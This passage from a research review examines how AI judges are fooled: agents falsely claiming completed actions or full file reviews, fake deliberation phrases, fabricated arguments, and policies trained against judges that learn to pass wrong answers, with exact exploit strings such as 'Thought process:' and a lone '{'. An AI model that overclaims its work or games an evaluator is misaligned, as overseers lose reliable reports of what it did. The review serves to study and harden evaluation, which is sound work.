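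| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown screenshots | 29% | 56% | 27.3 | 94% |
| GPT-4o, shown text captions | 23% | 41% | 17.5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 23% | 7.8 | 50% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 14% | 7.5 | 117% |

o4-mini had the largest relative increase in FPR but the smallest increase in percentage points, and it accepted fewer failed runs after the rewriting than GPT-4o did before. For someone using the judge, the FPR after the rewriting matters more than either measure of the increase.

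With screenshots, GPT-4o switched to "success" on 42% of the failed runs that it had correctly rejected. Replacing each screenshot with a written description reduced this effect but left most of it, which suggests that poor image reading is not the main cause.

In one of these records, the task was to book a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the mistake in the original record. It judged the run a success after the agent's thought was rewritten to claim that the system had confirmed the correct date, even though the click on 31 March was still in the record. Other judges accepted effort in place of a finished task, or excused a failure because of a made-up obstacle in the rewritten thoughts.

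Rewritten records are artificial, so *Gaming the Judge* also reports a small trial with live agents. Two agents used the same model on 50 tasks, but one was told to describe problems faithfully and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Their true success rates were nearly the same. As judges, GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points. These gaps are not all due to tone, because judges also pass some failed runs by agents that report honestly.

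Agents also make false reports without being told to. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program checks whether the agent changed the database correctly. In 616 (36%), the agent's last message claimed, without support in the records, that it had completed an action such as a refund. Three judges scored these runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for success, on a scale from 0 to 1, than failed runs in which the agent admitted failing.

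That gap alone doesn't show that the judges were gullible, because an agent that admits failure has almost certainly failed and a judge is right to mark it down. Advani's smaller test is more informative. GPT-4o rewrote the last message of honest failures as a confident report of success, while the rest of the record stayed the same. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 39%. The rewriting also removed an admission of failure as well as adding a claim of success, so the test can't separate the two effects.

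False reports only partly explain why judges miss these failures. Advani measured how well five judges separated false claims of success from real successes using AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen failure worse than a randomly chosen success. A score of 0.5 means guessing. The judges scored 0.48 to 0.58 with the full record. When Advani removed the last message, which contained the claim, they scored 0.52 to 0.64, so they could still barely tell that the database was wrong.

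People can miss such failures too. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted all pending T-shirt orders changed. The agent said it had made both changes, but it had left one order untouched. The conversation scored 7 out of 7 on the automated measures of customer satisfaction, and a human panel gave it 5.5.

### Checks that the judge can repeat

A check is inspectable if the text contains enough for the judge to redo it or compare it with a record, and merely asserted if not. Suppose a candidate solves 2x + 5 = 11 and gets x = 3. "I verified this by substitution" gives the judge only the candidate's claim, but if the candidate adds that 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, the judge can quickly repeat the check.

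Judges may not inspect a check even when they can. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* had the contradicting screenshots, and Brown and colleagues' judges could query the database. But an inspectable check gives a careful judge evidence to examine and makes it possible to count false claims.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) used run transcripts, which show the files an agent opened, to measure how often agents claim reviews they did not do. Twelve models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, reviewed collections of files, such as a set of mathematical proofs that needed vetting before sign-off. The standard was lenient, because an agent counted as having read a file if it saw a single line unique to that file.

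The agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those 774 runs (52.8%), said nothing about the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Even if the agents had claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where they opened every file, at most 366 of 775 claims, or 47%, would have been true. Without the claim, the estimated chance of a complete review would be 32%. A judge should therefore treat a claimed review as weak evidence at best, and can settle the question by checking the transcript.

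A transcript is more useful than a recorded score for checking an agent's claim of success, because the score may be wrong. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares the claim with a fresh grading of the run, so that an error by the original grader does not make an honest agent look dishonest.

An ordinary answer to a maths question comes without a log of actions. Any check would have taken place in the chain of thought, which the judge may not see, and even there a model can say it has checked its work without doing so, as in the Green Day example. The judge can therefore find out whether the work is right, but not whether the candidate checked it.

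No published experiment seems to test a first-person claim such as "I double-checked this" by adding it to an otherwise unchanged answer, so the evidence is indirect, and it is mixed. The "correct code" comment had a large effect on older judges, but it states a verdict without mentioning a check. Hwang and colleagues' sentence describes a check by someone else and had little effect on most judges. The careful style in *Gaming the Judge* includes self-checks but adds no new claim about the outcome, and it had less effect than any other rewriting. Advani's rewritten messages are in the agent's own voice and changed about a quarter of the verdicts, but they report a completed action. These results suggest that a claimed outcome sways judges more than a display of care, though the tasks and judges differ too much for a firm comparison.

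An easy, direct test would show judges the same correct and wrong answers in four versions: unchanged, with a neutral sentence of equal length, with an unsupported claim to have checked, and with a check written out in full. The difference in scores between the last two versions would show whether judges reward checking or only the mention of it. This matters in practice because a policy can learn to make such claims in training. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a policy that ended 56 of 541 answers by claiming to have met the requirements, compared with 1 of 541 before training.

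## Whether judges that reason at length resist

A reasoning judge writes a long chain of thought before its verdict. Unlike most of the judges described so far, it has room to solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the candidate's. But it may also adopt a faulty argument and build on it. Researchers have reported both outcomes, sometimes in the same study.

### Evidence that reasoning helps

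*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, testing small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The judges picked the better answer in each pair from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges and reward models. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, by 10.5 points and less than doubled the computation. Giving the non-reasoning version seven solved examples raised its accuracy by 4.5 points and took eight times the computation.

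Jayarao and colleagues then altered 1,000 pairs in six ways and measured how often the 4-billion model's verdict stayed the same.

| Alteration | Same verdict, reasoning off | Same verdict, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Answer attributed to a named system or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
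| Author's gender, race or health status added | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant personal detail added | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse answer lengthened | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Average | 85.3% | 91.1% |

Like CALM's robustness rate, these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. They come from a single small model, and the two modes used different sampling settings. Without repeat runs on unaltered pairs, it is unclear how many verdict changes are random. None of the alterations adds a derivation. The closest is lengthening the answer, which changed more verdicts than any other alteration in both modes.

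*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested larger judges. It compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a standard model from the same family, and Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70b, a version of it trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The judges chose between answers in four sets of human preference data and answered multiple-choice questions in four academic subjects. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after a false claim in favour of the wrong answer.

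| False claim | Questions | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people agree | Preference | −32.5 | −20.5 | −36.5 | −27.8 |
| Most people agree | Factual | −3.3 | −2.3 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| An authority agrees | Preference | −0.3 | +2.5 | −0.8 | +3.0 |
| An authority agrees | Factual | −22.0 | −11.3 | −13.8 | −19.8 |

Majority claims lowered R1's accuracy less than V3's on all four preference sets. On one set, R1 fell from 73% to 37% and V3 from 70% to 25%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe reasoning models as more vulnerable to these claims, citing R1's drop on that set. The order of the answers also biased R1 less than V3. On preference data, accuracy was higher when the right answer came second than when it came first, by an average of 35 points for V3 and 11 points for R1.

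R1-70b shows no such consistent advantage over Llama. The small differences in the table mean little, because accuracy varied between tests even without a false claim. R1 got 76% of the chemistry questions right in one test and 91% in the other.

### Phrases that imitate deliberation

The same study also found that inserting "wait, let me think about it" between two options made judges more likely to choose the second. In a follow-up, *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called THEATER around this effect and concluded that reasoning models are easier to mislead than standard ones.

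THEATER covers ten reasoning models and seven standard ones, from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI. Each model judged 100 pairs from each of eight datasets, four of human preferences and four of factual questions with one right and one wrong option. The benchmark adds six kinds of text to the pairs. Three are short phrases placed between the two options: "wait... wait", "Let me think" and "However, on the second thought". The other three are arguments for the wrong option, placed after both options. One is a single sentence claiming that experts favour the wrong option, one gives a few steps of reasoning, and one first supports the right option and then switches to the wrong one.

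The most striking result for the short phrases is that OpenAI's o1 fell from 79% to 65% on preference data. The averages for the three phrases, shown in the table and calculated from THEATER's results for each set, are less striking.

| Questions and judges | Accuracy, no phrase | Accuracy, with phrase | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, standard | 73.8% | 66.4% | 20% |
| Preference, reasoning | 68.8% | 63.7% | 25% |
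| Factual, standard | 86.0% | 82.5% | 13% |
| Factual, reasoning | 81.5% | 78.9% | 16% |

Reasoning models changed their verdicts more often than standard models but lost less accuracy. With only two options, every changed verdict goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the two columns together give the number that went each way. Of every 100 verdicts on preference data, reasoning models changed about 15 from right to wrong and about 10 from wrong to right. For standard models, the numbers were about 14 and 6.

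The phrase should pull judges towards the second option, which was always wrong, so it can hardly explain the corrections, but chance can. THEATER sampled every judge at a temperature of 0.7, at which the same prompt can produce different verdicts, and did not measure how often verdicts changed when nothing was added. Long chains of thought may vary more from run to run. The extra changes among reasoning models are therefore weak evidence that the phrases misled them more.

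The wrong option always came second, so the test also cannot distinguish a pull towards errors from a pull towards whatever follows the phrase. A pull towards whatever follows might have raised accuracy if the right option had come second. It would also limit what a policy could gain from the phrase, since adding the phrase to the end of its own answer would help the next candidate.

Two figures from THEATER's pilot experiment are also inconsistent. On 100 history questions, o1's accuracy fell by 6 points after "let me think", although 96% of its verdicts reportedly stayed the same. Four changed verdicts can lower accuracy by at most 4 points.

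Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, repeated the "wait" test on 500 pairs from human preference data, again with the better answer first. The share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong was 11.4% for DeepSeek-R1, 11.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.5% for o4-mini. It was 8.7% for Kimi K2, a large standard model, but 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. With a few hundred correct verdicts per judge, the differences among the first four could be due to chance.

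Zhou and colleagues tested twelve kinds of alteration and concluded that strong reasoning reduces bias. But Kimi K2, a standard general-purpose judge, changed 12.4% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones, almost the same as the 12.3% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. The standard judges that did much worse were smaller or older, so the gap may reflect general ability more than reasoning.

### Fabricated arguments for the wrong option

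Arguments lowered accuracy more than phrases did. On THEATER's chemistry questions, the standard models averaged 78% without added text and between 39% and 43% with an argument for the wrong option, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The reasoning models' average fell from 76% to between 55% and 59%.

The two groups contain different models, so this is weaker evidence for reasoning than it looks. The standard group includes Qwen2.5-7B, which scored between 5% and 14%. Comparing reasoning models with standard models from the same developer gives a less clear result.

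| Standard model → reasoning model | Claim about experts | A few steps of reasoning | Feigned reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 37% → 80% | 35% → 84% | 26% → 84% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 44% → 40% | 33% → 35% | 21% → 22% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 55% → 52% | 73% → 50% | 74% → 55% |
| GPT-5 chat → GPT-5 | 53% → 58% | 65% → 63% | 76% → 64% |

Only R1 did much better than its standard counterpart. o1 did worse than GPT-4o against the two longer arguments. Each score is based on 100 questions, so differences of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. On Truthy-DPO, the preference set where the phrases lowered accuracy most, reasoning models scored 44% to 60% with the arguments added, about the same as standard models (49% to 60%).

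A displayed derivation is part of a candidate's answer, but THEATER's arguments appear outside both options, where a judge could take them for a remark by whoever wrote the prompt. They are more like the false reviewer notes that Brown and colleagues gave to judges that had tools. A policy could put an argument in the same place only when its answer came last. THEATER is therefore better evidence of how judges treat an outside opinion than of whether they can find the error in a candidate's own working.

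### Whether the judge admits the influence

A judge's chain of thought might reveal what swayed it. Wang and colleagues examined the thinking of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, since OpenAI does not publish its models' traces. They report that the phrases suppress the judges' doubt and that the judges treat fabricated arguments as their own thoughts.

Wang and colleagues print only six pairs of traces, one for each kind of added text, and these do not fully support the reading. In one pair, adding "Let me think" reduced QwQ's expressions of uncertainty from four to one. They say that QwQ also switched to the wrong option, but the printed trace still picks the right one, as does the R1 trace with "wait... wait". Two other examples use the same pair of answers in the same order, but under the stated design the first answer would have to be right in one example and wrong in the other.

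The traces with arguments are more informative. R1 repeated the claim that many experts preferred one answer, added that it had to think this through, and then decided that the experts probably had a good reason. In another example, it copied an inserted sentence about combining chemical reactions almost word for word, but the chemistry in that sentence was sound. These cases show that a judge can work text from the prompt into its reasoning, but six examples are too few to show how often it does so or how often the text changes the verdict.

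Experiments on short justifications found larger effects. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false labels to 100 pairs of explanations for lay readers and 100 pairs of short stories, then swapped the labels within each pair. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950, but 42% of the time with the labels reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 58% to 42%. Swapping labels that named an expert and an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first explanation by 18 percentage points. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its justifications. Both instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

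A follow-up with six judges, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found two exceptions. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its justifications for the explanations, and Qwen3-235B in 57%. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the label did not stop it from having an effect. (A judge that prefers a newer explanation may also have a sensible reason, since an answer from 1950 could be out of date.)

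The omissions in the judges' stated reasons are weaker evidence about reasoning judges than they seem. The prompt asked for the choice first and then a brief reason, so the reason could only justify a choice already made. A chain of thought comes before the choice and might mention more.

Judges also mention some cues more readily than others. Ye and colleagues found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but left other influences unmentioned. A judge can present a derivation, like a citation, as a good reason for accepting an answer. The judge might then discuss the derivation at length in its chain of thought but give no sign of having failed to check it.

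### Judges from 2026

No published experiment seems to have had current reasoning judges grade the same wrong answers with and without a derivation, both with long reasoning and without it. Cai and colleagues tested judges from 2026, two of which did not become more lenient, but they kept the judges' reasoning to a minimum.

The closest evidence comes from Brown and colleagues, whose judges could investigate an agent's work over many steps. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, a false expert note overturned correct verdicts more often in runs where the judge took more steps (correlations of 0.23 and 0.21). For the open-weight judges gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, it did so less often in longer runs (−0.27 and −0.12). Longer investigation did not protect the Claude judges, but the correlations are too weak to show that it harmed them. Harder cases probably take more steps and are also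 easier to overturn, which could explain the pattern.

The extra effort sometimes helped. When the note led the judge to correct a wrong verdict, about a third of the corrections came from a real check that the judge had skipped the first time.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five current models with and without their reasoning modes on moral dilemmas. Reasoning made three of the models less sensitive to the demographic details of the people involved and none more sensitive. It barely changed how often the models agreed with one another overall. The average amount of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per verdict for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so a study that labels both kinds of judge "reasoning" may be comparing a sentence or two of thought with several pages.

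### Ability, type of question and strictness

Reasoning seems to protect a judge mainly when it helps it work out the answer. In the test with false authorities, DeepSeek-R1 got 94% of the maths questions right unaided and V3 got 60%. The false authority lowered R1's score by 3 points and V3's by 27. On chemistry, R1 scored 91% unaided and V3 51%, and their scores fell by 13 and 31 points. On history and psychology, the two models were within 4 points of each other unaided, and their scores fell by almost the same amount.

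Jayarao and colleagues' results show a similar pattern, and the table breaks them down by kind of question. The consistency figures average five alterations and leave out lengthening, which they tested on only two of the four kinds.

| Kind of question | Accuracy, reasoning off → on | Consistency, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% → 96.1% | 95.1% → 95.3% |
| Safety | 84.2% → 87.7% | 92.0% → 94.1% |
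| Hard chat | 60.1% → 78.8% | 80.2% → 85.0% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% → 96.1% | 83.2% → 96.1% |

Reasoning did not make judges more consistent where it did not make them more accurate. More accurate models also tend to be more consistent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32.0% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only 11.7% to 14.7% for the much stronger MiniMax models. Across eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of such changes was −0.96. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a judge that reverses its choice when the order changes must be wrong in one of the two orders.

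Ability helps less when a judge already has the right answer but changes its verdict anyway. This was usually the case when the false note in Brown and colleagues' experiment overturned a Claude judge's verdict. All four judges in that experiment were about equally susceptible.

The type of question matters too, but which type is most vulnerable depends on the kind of false claim, whereas THEATER suggests that preference data is always the weak point. In the table of false claims, majority opinion did great damage on preference questions and almost none on factual ones, while a cited authority did the reverse. Judges seem to give weight to a claim that would be relevant if it were true. Majority opinion is good evidence about which answer people prefer, and an expert's view is good evidence about chemistry. By that logic, a derivation should have the most influence on questions whose answers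 can be derived, which are also the questions where a judge that reasons can check it.

A judge's initial strictness affects how far its verdicts can shift. Tu and colleagues included two models from the same family, GLM4-32B and its reasoning counterpart, GLM4-Z1-32B. The table shows how these two models judged Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions.

| Measure | GLM4-32B, answer only → with reasoning | GLM4-Z1-32B, answer only → with reasoning |
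|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 61% → 83% | 19% → 57% |
| Correct answers accepted | 97% → 99% | 75% → 85% |
| d' | 1.5 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.9 |
| c | −1.1 → −1.7 | 0.1 → −0.6 |

The reasoning sibling, Z1, was much stricter at first, but its FPR rose by 38 points, compared with 22 for GLM4-32B. GLM4-32B had less room to rise because it already accepted most wrong answers. Measured by c, the two judges became more lenient by similar amounts (0.6 and 0.7). They differed more clearly in d'. Without the reasoning, they were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but with it Z1 became clearly worse. Z1 still accepted fewer wrong answers than GLM4-32B in both conditions, and the pattern was the same for answers from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

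Some of Z1's strictness was a general tendency to reject answers, including correct ones. On GSM8K, it rejected 268 of the 470 correct answers when it saw only the answer and 60 when it also saw the reasoning. Z1 had to give a one-word verdict, so it could not use the long reasoning it was trained for. The pair therefore shows how that training changed a judge's immediate verdicts. It is untested whether Z1 would still have rejected the wrong answers if it had first worked through the questions.

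## How cheaply a trained model can produce these signals

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote or edited the text that swayed the judge, but training on a judge's verdicts can produce such text without anyone intending it. We can measure how much training this takes by counting the verdicts a policy needs before the judge starts to accept many more wrong answers. Some signals take about a thousand verdicts, but patterns that policies almost never write could take millions.

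### Openers and punctuation marks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the shortest of these signals by accident. While they were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only a reasoning opener, such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", with no derivation after it. The judge accepted these openers even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

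Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten such responses to questions from five benchmarks. Six were openers, and the other four were each a blank space or a single punctuation mark. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error. The table shows the FPR for three of the ten, averaged here over the five benchmarks.

| Judge | Blank space | Full stop | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
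|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 87% | 84% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57% | 66% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 6% | 35% |
| o1 | 5% | 1% | 14% |

The promise of reasoning seems to matter for GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted the opener more often than the blank or the full stop. But persuasion can't be the whole explanation, because Llama accepted the blank more often than the opener, and Claude accepted the two about equally often. Perhaps a judge given nothing to grade grades the reference answer instead. In support of this guess, Qwen2.5-72B's average FPR on GSM8K fell from 88% to zero when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference.

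Openers such as "Thought process:" work less well on newer judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave that string to two judges released in 2026 as the answer to 471 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted it on 1.5% of them and Qwen3.6-35B on 3.2%. But Qwen3.6-35B also accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%, so a judge that rejects almost every meaningless string can still accept one of them on most problems.

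### Picking the judge's favourite

Best-of-n sampling can exploit a judge's errors even without training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and then accept or reject each program. Hidden unit tests showed which programs worked.

With one program per problem, 27% of the programs worked but the judge passed about 47%, a gap of 20 points. When the judge could choose from all 16 programs for each problem, 29% of the chosen programs worked but it passed about 88%, a gap of 59 points.

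Part of this rise comes from having 16 programs to choose from, since a judge that accepts 45% of wrong programs, as this one did in a related test, will usually accept at least one. The flat quality is more informative, because a discerning judge should have picked working programs more often. But a judge can only improve the choice on problems where some of the 16 programs work and others fail. If the 16 usually all worked or all failed, even a perfect judge would have helped little.

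Zhou also had other judges grade the same 1,920 programs. The gap with 16 candidates was 38 points for the larger Qwen3-8B and 52 for Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was −11 points with strict grading instructions and +72 with more lenient ones, so the wording of the judge's instructions can affect the gap as much as the choice of judge.

### Two rounds of self-play

Zhou's main experiment adds training. It uses self-play, in which a single model writes the answers and grades them. Each round works as follows:

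1. Qwen3-4B answers 128 GSM8K questions, four times each.
2. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 1 without a reference. A score of 0.5 or more counts as an acceptance.
3. Where the model accepted some answers to a question and rejected others, an accepted and a rejected answer form a pair.
4. Direct preference optimisation trains the model towards the accepted answer in each pair.

Two rounds require only 1,024 graded answers. Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 new questions, checking each final answer against a key that the judge never saw. The share of answers the judge marked correct had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the model's actual accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

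The starting figures help explain why so little training was enough. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and 96% of correct ones, but wrong answers were so common that they made up about 72% of accepted answers. Nearly all the rejected answers were wrong too. Most pairs must therefore have taught the model to prefer one wrong answer to another only because the judge had accepted the first.

After training, the judge still accepted 96% of correct answers, but it also accepted 91% of wrong ones. Its d' fell from about 1.4 to 0.5. Self-play made the policy's wrong answers harder to tell from its right ones, whereas the explanations in Cai and colleagues' experiments made judges more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike.

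Since the model also graded itself, training could have made it a more lenient judge instead of a more convincing writer. Zhou tested this by having a frozen copy of the original judge grade the new answers. On a 128-question subset, that judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing.

Another control used the same training method, but with pairs chosen by exact match with the correct answer. This raised accuracy by 3 points and left the gap almost unchanged. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method.

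Zhou describes the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training as shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and incorrect arithmetic, so they do not look like tricks. He reports no added claims of checking, but he did not count them. The judge already had instructions to solve the problem independently and to distrust any instructions inside the answer, but it had only 256 tokens for its whole response.

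The same answers also misled other judges. Between the two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's FPR rose from 48% to 57%, Gemma-3-12B's from 76% to 92% and Qwen3-14B's from 57% to 77%. None of these judges took part in the training, so the policy had learned something about making answers look right that was not specific to its own judge. Llama's FPR rose much less than the self-judge's, though, so some of what the policy learned was probably specific to the self-judge.

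The result depends on the random seed as well as on the judge. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds. In three runs the gap grew from 41 points to between 56 and 63, and in the other two the pass rate did not rise. Answers also became longer in those three runs, so short errors are not a reliable sign of this kind of training.

### Accuracy limits the damage

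Zhou compared the ceiling on the judge-truth gap, 1 − accuracy, with the gap after self-play in four settings.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | FPR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, altered GSM8K questions, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
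| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 11 points | −4 points | not reported |

Zhou deliberately lowered the accuracy in the first two rows by suppressing the model's reasoning, to create a policy that is often wrong on a task the judge could solve. A model that reasons normally about grade-school maths gets most answers right, which leaves little room for inflation. The judge in the third row still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so a small gap does not prove that a judge is sound.

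The ceiling follows from the definition of the gap, so no experiment could disprove it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The assumption that training leaves accuracy unchanged can fail, however, and if accuracy falls, the ceiling rises. This happened in some of the training runs in Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026).

### Training against a separate judge

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against fixed judges. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each question and learns from how each one scores relative to the others. Each step used 64 answers to GSM8K questions. The judge saw the question and the solution but no reference, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

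Wang put the onset of judge hacking at the point where the FPR had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. The table gives the results for the smaller policy. The number of graded answers is the average onset step multiplied by 64.

| Judge | Answers graded before onset | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Policy's accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 800 | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
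| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 900 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,100 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,100 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,200 | 45% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,500 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,200 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

Training the policy again took about a thousand graded answers for most judges and about three thousand for the best one. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, the policy ended up right 2% of the time while the judge accepted almost everything, a gap of about 98 points. If the policy had kept its starting accuracy of 33%, the gap could have been at most 67 points.

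Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less. Across families, size was a poor predictor, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters finished anywhere from 47% to 89%. A judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones better predicted how badly it was eventually fooled.

Wang repeated the training, this time rewarding correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points, after showing no clear gain under any judge. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, so the judges alone cannot explain why it failed to improve under them.

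The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 had the wrong plan, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the question. The strongest judge accepted one in which the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. In most runs, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those it rejected.

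Answers transferred less well to another judge than in Zhou's experiment. Those that fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B hardly fooled Llama-3.2-3B, and those that fooled the larger Qwen judges only partly fooled it.

### Exposure

A judge can have many weaknesses, and a policy will not necessarily find all of them. Lyu and colleagues propose that a policy first exploits the pattern with the highest exposure:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × FPR

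Propensity is the share of the policy's answers that show the pattern before training. Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers with that pattern in each training step. A pattern therefore has no effect if the policy never writes it or the judge always rejects it.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths questions using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Judges that had the reference answer graded 256 answers per step. The researchers studied 14 kinds of empty response, including stray symbols, opening phrases, fake system messages and bare claims of correctness. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with these empty responses. By varying the share they replaced, they could change the model's initial tendency to produce empty responses without changing the judge's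 false positive rate.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and the highest propensity in only 2.

Six further runs each tested two competing patterns, chosen so that their order by exposure differed from their order by FPR or by propensity. The table shows one run for each pair.

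| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | FPR | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| A lone "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
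| A fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

For the first row, 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded answers per step. The claim that cites theorems was more persuasive, but the policy wrote it too rarely to earn rewards as fast. Exposure identified the right pattern in all six runs.

Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. In three of these runs, the other pattern later took over because the judge accepted it more often. Exposure also ignores how often the judge accepts the policy's other answers, which matters because GRPO rewards an answer only if it scores above its group's average. In one run, a fake system message had an FPR of 30%, barely above the judge's 26% acceptance rate for all answers, and it never spread.

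### The cost of a rare pattern

In the main runs, the policy collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers of a given kind before exploitation began. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on these patterns, fitted any of the 14 kinds. Even if a judge accepted all of them, a step with 256 answers would contain fewer than 0.03 rewarded ones on average. At that rate, the original model would need roughly 8,000 to 27,000 steps, or 2 to 7 million graded answers, to collect that many rewarded answers.

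This estimate is a long extrapolation, since every run with exploitation started at an exposure of about 2 or more. A pattern also becomes more common as it accumulates rewards, which would shorten the wait. But the estimate fits the unmodified policies, which showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

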